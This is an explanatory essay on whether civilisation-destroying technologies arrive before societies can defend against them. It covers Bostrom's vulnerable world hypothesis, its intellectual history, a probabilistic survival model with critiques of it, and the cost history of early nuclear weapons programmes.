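# Do dangerous technologies arrive before a civilisation can survive them?

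## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

A technological black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody knows whether the urn holds a black one, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn. The worry is that such technologies may exist and be easy to reach, so a civilisation might develop one early in its history, while it still lives on a single planet and has no defence ready. If there are many civilisations, many of them might end that way.

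### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Nobody knew then that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if it had turned out instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

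Szilard could have tried secrecy, as he did in real history when he asked other physicists not to publish. In the imagined world, if he gives them no reason, they will mostly ignore him, and if he gives the reason, he has told them the secret. Meanwhile physics advances until any inventive science student can work it out. Even if he reaches President Roosevelt with Einstein's help, as he did in real history, and Roosevelt somehow bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the government has to shut university physics departments without explaining why. The expelled students and professors try to guess the secret, and some of them guess right. One of those then reveals it, to impress a colleague or out of a belief that the public has a right to know. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them will act approaches certainty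 as their number grows. Even if no American talked, physicists abroad would make the same discovery.

Banning the materials would not work either. A society without metal could barely remain a civilisation. A government could outlaw glass and confiscate window panes, but shards would lie about for a long time, and people would hide batteries from the police. Bostrom thinks the political will for such a ban would probably appear only after a few cities had been destroyed. In what he calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without glass or electricity, and submit to constant surveillance, and anyone caught with the wrong materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one. The knowledge of how to build the weapons would survive the collapse, so the danger would return as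 soon as somebody relearned how to make sheet glass and a generator.

This counterfactual is no evidence that any real technology is like that, but it weakens the case for crediting treaties and good sense with keeping the bomb in few hands. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. But the treaties relied on a scarce material that governments could guard, and without it, equally sensible diplomats would have had nothing to count or lock up.

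### The argument in four premises

Without the glass and the batteries, the argument comes to this:

1. Some capability that a civilisation can reach lets a few actors, or one error, ruin everything.
2. The capability comes early, before there is protection against it.
3. It spreads, or other people rediscover it.
4. Somebody uses it, or blunders.

In the easy nukes story, Bostrom stipulates the destructive capability and mostly argues that the knowledge would spread. He bases the claim that somebody would use the capability on the variety of human character. Among enough people there will be a few, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

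The claim about timing is the easiest to overlook, but a dangerous discovery matters much less to people who already have a defence against it. A good deal of the disagreement should also be about timing, because someone can accept that black balls exist and still expect protection to come first.

The premises are connected. An easy technology will tend to arrive sooner than a hard one, and to spread faster and to more people, so evidence about how easy a technology is bears on every premise. Accidents are a partial exception. If one mistaken experiment could destroy civilisation, the technology would not need to spread, because even a careful, well-meaning first user could cause the disaster.

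### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's own thesis, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is more general. He proposes that if technological development continues, people will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Two of the terms in this hypothesis need explaining.

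Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they see vital security interests at stake. The world's many people and governments also have varied motives. Most are self-interested, but an "apocalyptic residual" would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Scholars of international relations already use "anarchy" to mean the lack of a world government. Bostrom extends the word to states' limited control over their own people. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and that failure would matter far more if each murderer could destroy a city. His possible general remedies, much stronger preventive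 policing and global governance, follow directly from this definition.

An event counts as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which he estimates reduced world output by at most 15 per cent. Most of that loss was regained a few years later.

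Devastation on this scale falls far short of extinction. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would pass the threshold and leave more than six billion people alive. Bostrom set the bar this low because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance, and people might reasonably accept those to avoid something much less severe than extinction. He separates out a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The two versions are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. For instance, self-destruction can explain why we have not heard from other civilisations only if they end or stay crippled, since one that lost a sixth of its people could be using radio telescopes again within a few generations.

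A second difference between the hypothesis and the worry is timing. Bostrom specifies the timing only as "at some point", so a world whose black ball was ten thousand years away would still be vulnerable by his definition. His hypothesis doesn't include the claim that black balls come early, so that claim needs its own support.

Bostrom sorts the ways a world could be vulnerable into four types:

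- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. His example is a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines, so that whoever fired first would come through relatively unscathed.
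- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up. Here he imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people go ahead because they sincerely think it worthwhile. In the example, a particle physics experiment starts a process that converts the Earth into strange matter, an outcome to which physicists assign a negligible chance.

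The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as type 1. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Terrorism would get worse, but most cities would probably survive. He then imagines a biological agent that takes the same team a year to make and kills billions from a single release. Only one group anywhere would have to succeed, so he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years.

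Types 2a and 2b don't require unusual people, because ordinary fear, greed or convenience is enough. The four premises therefore fit types 1 and 0 best. An arms race could still ruin a world that was free of both.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question" and says only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also doesn't think its truth would mean doom, because the hypothesis includes an "unless" condition. This position is modest enough that a reader who puts the chance that the hypothesis is true at one in five could agree with all of it.

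### A century of the same worry

Much of this is older than Bostrom. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), the chemist Frederick Soddy explained to a general audience what he and Rutherford had worked out a few years earlier, that radium disintegrates spontaneously, and he soon turned to what people might do with the energy. In 1915 he wrote that control of atomic energy could give anyone who wanted it "a private sun of his own" (quoted in Trenn, 1979, *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*). This is an attractive forecast of plenty, but it also fairly describes the easy nukes world. Soddy held that scientists would share the blame for civilisation's future plight, because they could not accept responsibility for the upheavals their work produced. In the first chapter of his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells named Soddy among those working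 on how to tap atomic energy, and had a character solve the problem in 1933, coincidentally the year of Szilard's walk.

After Hiroshima the question moved from individuals to states. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that room to expand had always been the industrial revolution's safety factor. Societies absorbed the disturbance from new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units, but by the 1950s they were running out of room. He thought that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could now prove decisive in less time than it would take to devise countermeasures, which is the military form of the premise about timing. For the explosiveness people would be able to contrive by 1980, he wrote, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". He refused to say whether war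 would come by then, so the lack of one does not refute him. As a safeguard, he proposed a long series of "small, correct decisions" rather than a grand scheme.

Astronomers came at the matter from a different side. They wanted to know how many civilisations there might be to talk to, and the answer depends on how long each one lasts. In a paper in *Science* in 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested, as Time magazine reported, that the flowering of an advanced society might last only a few thousand years, so that two would seldom overlap. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, set out the arithmetic. If the galaxy has $N_h$ habitable planets, and each goes through one technological period of length $L$ at some time in the last $T$ years, then the number of technological civilisations alive at once is

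$$N = N_h \times \frac{L}{T}.$$

Two billion habitable planets, a $T$ of five billion years and an $L$ of 100,000 years give 40,000 civilisations, with about 500 light-years between neighbours. Reducing $L$ to 5,000 years leaves only 2,000 civilisations. He admitted that the 100,000-year figure was a free guess.

A short $L$ need not mean that civilisations destroy themselves, either. Von Hoerner thought they might lose interest in technology. But he also listed self-destruction among the crises that science brings on, and wondered whether every surviving civilisation must have adopted a great deal of "regimentation and stabilization", at the risk of stagnating permanently. Bostrom raised a similar trade-off half a century later.

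The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American Carl Sagan discussed how long civilisations last in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), a book by Shklovskii that Sagan roughly doubled in length. In 1978, Sagan considered the idea that all civilisations destroy themselves before they get much further than ours, and called such despair "quite premature". The physicist Michael Nielsen uses the passage as an epigraph in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Sagan's lasting contribution was the phrase "technological adolescence", for the stage at which a species has the power to destroy itself and may lack the maturity to refrain. The metaphor is fairly hopeful, since most adolescents survive to adulthood.

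Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the worry about individuals in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He contrasted twentieth-century weapons, which took rare materials, protected information or large-scale programmes, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, for which he thought knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made it worse, because a bomb goes off once, while one self-copying organism or machine can become many. He had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The weak point in Joy's argument is the assumption that knowledge alone is enough. If a technology also takes scarce equipment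 or practised skill, those requirements still limit who can use it, and his contrast loses much of its force.

Three years later, in *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of civilisation surviving to 2100 at no better than even. That figure is only an informed guess. Nielsen knows of many earlier authors with the same idea, but considers Bostrom's 2019 paper the first in-depth analysis of it.

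In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, revived Sagan's phrase in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived this stage without destroying itself. He closes by imagining the same story on thousands of worlds, with thinking machines as the last and hardest test. Amodei also quotes Joy at length on the empowerment of extreme individuals and calls him prescient, but he rejects Joy's remedy of giving up whole areas of technology. Amodei's company builds the technology he is warning about, and he believes that nobody can stop it or even slow it substantially.

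### Friendly worlds, and degrees of vulnerability

The alternative to a vulnerable world has had less attention, perhaps because most people assume it without naming it. Nielsen calls it the friendly world hypothesis. He defines it roughly as the idea that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the extinction of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. He says he believed something like this for most of his life.

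Nielsen's version is not the strict opposite of Bostrom's, and Nielsen did not mean it to be. He writes of civilisation being extinguished, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. If some future technology was sure to kill two billion people but could never kill everyone, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum.

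Nielsen also doubts that anyone can settle the matter by experiment, or that intuition is much of a guide. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen's best illustration is a planet that obeys our own laws of physics, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin layer of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Magnesium, however, burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once someone had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, a single fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds, the inhabitants had always lived in a vulnerable world without any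 reason to suspect it, and learning more put them in danger.

The example also shows that vulnerability depends on more than physical law. The same spark would do nothing on a beach of silica sand. On Earth, how deadly a pathogen is depends on its hosts' immune systems, and how bad a fire gets depends on building materials and fire brigades. So a technology can be ruinous in one setting and manageable in another, and people partly choose the setting.

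Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, takes this further by asking how vulnerable the world is, rather than treating the idea as true or false. His rough answer is that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but posed no risk of human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, smaller actors could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at far lower cost. The first two judgements are fairly safe. The third depends on how hard the biology is in practice, and Nielsen, who is not a biologist, reports that the experts he talks to disagree sharply about how soon AI models will be able to design viruses to order.

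## If many people could destroy civilisation, would one of them do it?

A type 1 technology would let individuals or small groups destroy civilisation. Whether anyone did so would depend on how many people had the ability and how likely each was to use it. John Sotos, a physician, built a short model from those two quantities, with biotechnology in mind.

### Sotos's model

Let $E$ be the number of actors who could each end civilisation, and $P$ the chance that any given one of them does so in a year. One actor refrains for a year with probability $1-P$. If the actors decide independently, and $E$ and $P$ stay constant, the chance that all of them refrain for $y$ years is

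$$S(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}.$$

Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the median survival time:

$$y_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-E\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.7}{E \times P}.$$

The mean lifetime is the area under the survival curve, $1/(-E\ln(1-P))$. When $P$ is small, $-\ln(1-P)$ is almost exactly $P$, so the mean is approximately $1/(E \times P)$. The mean is always less than this, because $-\ln(1-P)$ is always larger than $P$. Sotos uses $1/(E \times P)$ as a ceiling on $L$, the lifetime term in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations.

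To estimate $E$, Sotos went to PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, and used as a stand-in the roughly 180,000 people who had written five or more papers on genetics. The results then depend entirely on $P$:

| Chance per actor per year | Median survival | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 56 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 560 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 5,600 years |

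None of these geneticists can end civilisation today, so the figures describe a world in which the technology exists and all of them can use it. Sotos concluded that civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about people. That seems too strong, because his formula gives millennia when $P$ is one in a billion, and the model gives no way to tell whether that value is optimistic. Still, for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years with 180,000 such actors, $P$ has to be very low, about one in 2.6 billion. If a billion people had the power, it would have to be about one in 14 trillion.

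Some years earlier, Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had made the starker claim that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its rocket-building computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will die when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone. The timing looks reasonable for the one species we can check. People first went into space in 1961 and had a draft of their own genome about forty years later, which is almost immediately by astronomical standards. But "every" would require a very high hazard rate, which is the chance per year of the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. For only one civilisation in a billion to last a century, the hazard rate would have to be about 20 per cent a year. With 180,000 actors, that is a $P$ of more than one in a million.

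### Where the assumptions give way

Sotos's $P$ combines the chance of trying with the chance of succeeding. If each capable person had a one in ten million chance per year of trying, but only one attempt in a hundred worked, the median would rise from 39 years to 3,900. Someone would also make an attempt about every 56 years, giving everyone else plenty of warning.

The formula also treats the actors as independent. Suppose instead that the 180,000 people belonged to 1,800 groups of a hundred, and that each group acted or refrained as one, with the same $P$ as a single person. The yearly risk would be about a hundred times lower. In general, if each person's chance of acting stays the same, clustering makes it more likely that nobody acts. But groups pool money and skill, so a few of them may be more dangerous than many individuals. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni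 quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on AI and biotechnology at a British think tank. They complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups.

Imitation would raise the risk, especially if destroying civilisation took hundreds of separate attacks. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy nuke, everybody would be thinking about the idea and more people would act on it. If one release of a pathogen were enough to destroy civilisation, people could imitate only attempts that had failed or partly succeeded.

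Most experts also stay in their profession from one year to the next. Treating each year as an independent draw makes sense if the wish to destroy everything comes from a sudden breakdown or a new grievance. If it is a settled trait, a profession with no such person this year will probably have none next year, and most of the new risk comes from new entrants. Bostrom thinks it plausible, though he gives no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. At exactly one in a million, 180,000 experts would include 0.18 such people on average, so there would be an 84 per cent chance of none. If 6,000 newcomers replaced 6,000 leavers each year, the field would gain one such person about every 170 years.

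$E$ and $P$ won't stay constant. If 180,000 actors each have a one in ten million chance of destroying civilisation in a given year, the hazard is 1.8 per cent a year. If better defences halve that hazard every 20 years, the hazards of all future years add up to about 0.52, and the chance of surviving all of them is $e^{-0.52}$, or about 60 per cent. With any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the number of capable people doubles every 20 years and no defences appear, the median survival time falls from the 39 years expected under a constant hazard to about 25.

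### What uncertainty about the hazard does

Nobody knows $P$ to within a factor of a hundred. Sotos held that this uncertainty can only lower the chance of survival. That is a mistake, as a comparison between two cases with the same average hazard shows:

| Yearly hazard | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Even chance of 0.01% or 0.19% | 53% | 18% |

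Over 10,000 years, an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent already makes destruction almost certain, so nearly doubling it barely lowers the chance of survival. Cutting it to 0.01 per cent raises that chance to more than one in three. The chance of survival is a convex function of the hazard, so by Jensen's inequality the average chance across different hazards is at least the chance at the average hazard.

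Sotos would be partly right on one comparison. Suppose the best guess for $P$ is one in 100 million, but values ten times higher and ten times lower are just as likely. The average is then 3.7 in 100 million, because the high value pulls it up much more than the low one pulls it down. With 180,000 actors, the chance of surviving a century is 84 per cent if the best guess is correct and 66 per cent with the uncertainty included. For 1,000 years, including the uncertainty raises the chance from 17 per cent to 33 per cent, and for 10,000 years it raises the chance from one in 66 million to 5.5 per cent. So uncertainty over orders of magnitude makes civilisation less likely to survive the next few generations but more likely to last a very long time.

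The difference has to last. If the hazard changed at random between 0.01 and 0.19 per cent every year, only the average would matter, and survival over 1,000 years would be 37 per cent again.

The same arithmetic applies to a population of civilisations, some more dangerous to themselves than others. Sotos calculated that after 80 median lifetimes only one civilisation in $10^{24}$ would be left, and offered this as an explanation for why we see no others. The figure is a half multiplied by itself 80 times, which is correct only if all the civilisations have the same hazard. Suppose that most have a median lifetime of 39 years, but one in a thousand has a hazard a hundred times lower, perhaps because its people are more peaceable or its biology is harder to attack. After 80 of the shorter lifetimes, about 3,100 years, more than half of the safer civilisations are still there. That is one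 in 1,700 of the original civilisations, more than $10^{20}$ times as many as Sotos calculated. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that self-destruction has to be extremely reliable to explain why we see no other civilisations, and that even a 99 per cent rate would do little to explain it. A modest variation in hazard between civilisations is enough to prevent such reliability.

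### People who can already kill many

Nobody can measure $P$ directly, because hardly anyone has ever had the power to destroy civilisation. The nearest thing to data comes from people who can already kill hundreds on a moment's decision.

Airline pilots are the obvious example of people who could each kill many others. A Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2022) said there would be four pilot murder-suicides since 2013, with 554 deaths, if investigators confirmed preliminary evidence that a pilot deliberately crashed a China Eastern jet in March 2022. Deliberate crashes would then be the second-largest category of airline deaths worldwide. This count is uncertain because the death tolls add up to 554 only if they include Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 and whose cause nobody had established. *800 Lives Lost*, from AirlineRatings, counted about 800 deaths since 2014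 by adding Air India flight 171, which crashed in 2025, before anyone had confirmed the cause of that crash either.

If there were 300,000 airline pilots in each of the nine years of the Bloomberg count, the total is 2.7 million pilot-years. Four cases would then be a rate of about 1.5 per million pilot-years, and two cases would be about 0.7. So roughly one pilot in a million does this each year. With that rate and 180,000 actors, Sotos's formula gives a median survival time of about four years.

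There are good reasons not to use the pilot rate directly as $P$. A suicidal pilot may hardly be thinking about the passengers, and being willing to kill 150 strangers is very different from wanting everyone dead. Crashing a plane also takes only minutes and no preparation. On the other hand, airlines and regulators screen pilots, so the rate among unscreened people might be higher. If one in a thousand of the pilots who would crash a full aircraft would also end the world, $P$ is about one in a billion and the median returns to 3,900 years. The answer depends almost entirely on the size of this discount, and there is no data to show how big it should be.

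Officers in charge of nuclear weapons are closer in scale. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers must have been physically able to launch without authority. None of them launched, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If a thousand officers had the ability for forty years, the absence of a launch would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only values of $P$ above about one in 13,000.

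Biologists have a longer record, with almost no large-scale misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of Swiss scientists from more than 30 academic institutes, most of whom thought the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. One point raised in their discussion was that the tools had been around for years, yet research had led to only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. For Sotos's 180,000 geneticists over 25 years, one case is a rate of about two in ten million per person per year. That is uncomfortably close to the top row of the first table, but the letters killed five people with a disease that does not spread from person to person, and nothing suggests the sender wanted to kill everyone. A single event is also weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about forty times lower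 to nearly six times higher.

According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause catastrophe if the means were widely available. Sceptics take the same rarity as a sign that few people want to do this. The number of attacks can't show which view is right, because it depends on how many people are able to attack, how many of those are willing, and how often they succeed. If almost nobody is able, there will be almost no attacks however many people are willing.

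The residual has had at least some members. R.I.S.E., a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity with biological weapons, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons of mass destruction two decades later. R.I.S.E.'s members meant to survive, so they fit poorly with Bostrom's picture of people who would destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves. If their plan had succeeded, it would still have killed far more than 15 per cent of the population, his threshold for devastation. More people must be willing to cause devastation than extinction, so $P$ is higher for the weaker version of the vulnerable world hypothesis.

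### Ability and motive

In Sotos's formula, $P$ has to be the chance that someone able to destroy civilisation would do it. This could be much lower than the chance that a typical member of the public would do it if they were able to. Amodei thinks it is, because ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Few people like that want to kill strangers for no benefit. His exceptions are Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. He argues that such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

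He worries that AI will break the link. If a model could walk an average person through the work, a disturbed loner with the motive would gain the skills of a virologist. Both $E$ and $P$ in the formula would then rise. Suppose there are 180,000 experts with a $P$ of one in a billion, and AI extends the ability to 18 million people whose average $P$ is one in 100 million. The hazard rises a thousandfold, and the median falls from 3,900 years to just under four. The result depends on how much of the necessary ability an AI model can supply, which researchers have begun to measure for biology.

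*Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, with a few very capable actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain is long, the likely perpetrator is highly capable, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. To illustrate, suppose that weak actors complete each step half the time, strong actors complete each step 95 per cent of the time, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. With ten steps, a weak actor succeeds about once in a thousand tries and a strong one 60 per cent of the time, so the strong still account for most of the successes. With two steps, a weak actor succeeds 25 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, so the weak outnumber the strong among successful attackers by nearly 28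 to 1. This assumes that weak and strong actors are equally likely to try. If Amodei is right that the weak include more people with the motive, they would overtake the strong at a higher number of steps.

The evidence for the negative correlation is mostly anecdotal, and the pilots don't fit it well. They are trained, licensed people with careers to lose, yet about one in a million a year seems to crash a plane deliberately. Perhaps discipline and career prospects restrain people less than the months of work a biological attack would take, which would give them time to reconsider or be caught.

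Amodei's favourite objection is similar. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and a biological attack may not appeal to them. They might well infect themselves, it is hard to target particular people, it doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many of them have, and even with an AI model's help it could take more patience than they have. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put in the time. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as it becomes widely possible, but across millions of people and a few years he sees a serious risk of a major one, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". A few million deaths would be horrific, but far fewer than the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition, so someone can share Amodei's fear without thinking that civilisation would fall. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities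 and the Risk of Bioterrorism* acknowledges that experts disagree about lone attackers in particular. It combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events, because test results for AI models aren't enough to estimate the odds of an attack.

### Would a smaller residual help?

Better mental health care or less extremism might shrink the tiny minority who would destroy civilisation, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving it would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This seems to conflict with Sotos's formula, in which halving $P$ halves the hazard.

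Bostrom instead imagines that a technology has become easy for an average person to use, and that nobody knows how destructive it will be. If one person could kill at least a million people, he thinks the number is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths would then take between one and 1,200 attackers. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number of attackers required is above the new residual but no higher than the old one, which is a range of one factor of two. The full range, from a million to eight billion deaths per attacker, covers 3.9 factors of ten, and a factor of two is 0.3 of a factor of ten. The chance that halving the residual saves civilisation is therefore 0.3 divided by 3.9, or just under 8 per cent.

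Halving the number of potential attackers may make no difference. If one person in a million belonged to the residual and everybody had the technology, there would be about 8,000 potential attackers. Half of that is 4,000, still more than three times as many as the weakest technology in the range would need.

Where only a few thousand specialists have the ability, the expected number of attackers is well below one, and halving $P$ roughly halves the yearly risk, much as in Sotos's model. Bostrom himself says that closer screening of staff in certain laboratories could make a "meaningful dent" during the first few years of a dangerous biotechnology, before it gets easy enough for everyone else. If the hazard is otherwise constant, halving it only doubles the wait, from 39 years to 77 in Sotos's high case. Halving it helps more if defences will keep reducing it. In the earlier example, where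 defences halve a 1.8 per cent hazard every 20 years, starting with half the hazard raises the chance of surviving for good from 60 per cent to 77.

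## Could nuclear weapons have been easy to make?

The number of actors in Sotos's formula has stayed very small for nuclear weapons. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story imagines a world in which many actors could make them. How close the real world came to that depends on what made the bomb hard to build, and accounts of how the United States built the first one are a good place to look.

### Where the money went

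*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the costs of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, to estimate what Germany would have needed. The project cost about $2 billion, including $1.2 billion for the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and about $390 million for the site at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had cost about $74 million by the end of 1945. So almost 80 per cent of the money went on producing fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction, and less than 4 per cent on working out how to turn it into a weapon. Los Alamos also had a small share of the workforce, never more than about 2,500 people, while the whole project peaked at about 125,000.

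Fissile material is expensive because it occurs in nature mixed with a nearly identical substance. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element) needed for a uranium bomb. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them using a mass difference of little more than 1 per cent, repeating the process many times. The alternative, plutonium, has to be made in a reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel.

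The cost of energy was not what made nuclear weapons hard to build. Nielsen points out that a kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, is a little over four trillion joules, or about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost roughly $58,000. The energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotons, would cost less than a million dollars, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. Some later weapons cost less per kiloton than electricity. Nielsen puts the American B83 bomb at about $8,000 per kiloton, using an estimate that includes development but not the cost of keeping it in service.

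The wartime plants used far more energy than the bombs released. One of the Oak Ridge plants alone consumed 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours by the end of September 1945, about a hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima explosion. Nearly all of that effort went into sorting atoms, so conservation of energy does not rule out a cheap bomb. An easy way to sort the atoms would have made bombs much cheaper.

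Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. In 1943 the country generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and Allied bombers would have found plants on the scale of Oak Ridge hard to miss. Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940, though the odds would have been poor. It never began one. The German uranium project had an estimated budget of 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

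In the spring of 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, took a few days to write a memorandum on how a bomb could work. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent, so officials there never had a basis for spending serious money. Popp and colleagues consider this the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, which complicates the usual claim that knowledge was no barrier. The barrier was real, but weak if two people could get past it in a few days, and after August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb was possible.

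### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s American officials wondered how far a country could get towards a nuclear weapon without access to any secrets. In the spring of 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out by asking two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists stood in for the "Nth country", the next state to want the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the project.

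The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the team, working part-time, took nearly three years and put in about three person-years of effort. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, since a facial expression might have accidentally told them that they were on the right track. Afterwards, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

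The records also include an estimate of what a small country would have to spend to build such weapons. The main expense was producing the plutonium. A typical estimate was $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred. So although three people could do the design, building a weapon from it still required industrial facilities.

Even the design result has limits. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because the team's members were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the team also had help from experienced designers, who calculated the results of the tests the team described. A real Nth country would have had to learn how to run those tests and then run them itself.

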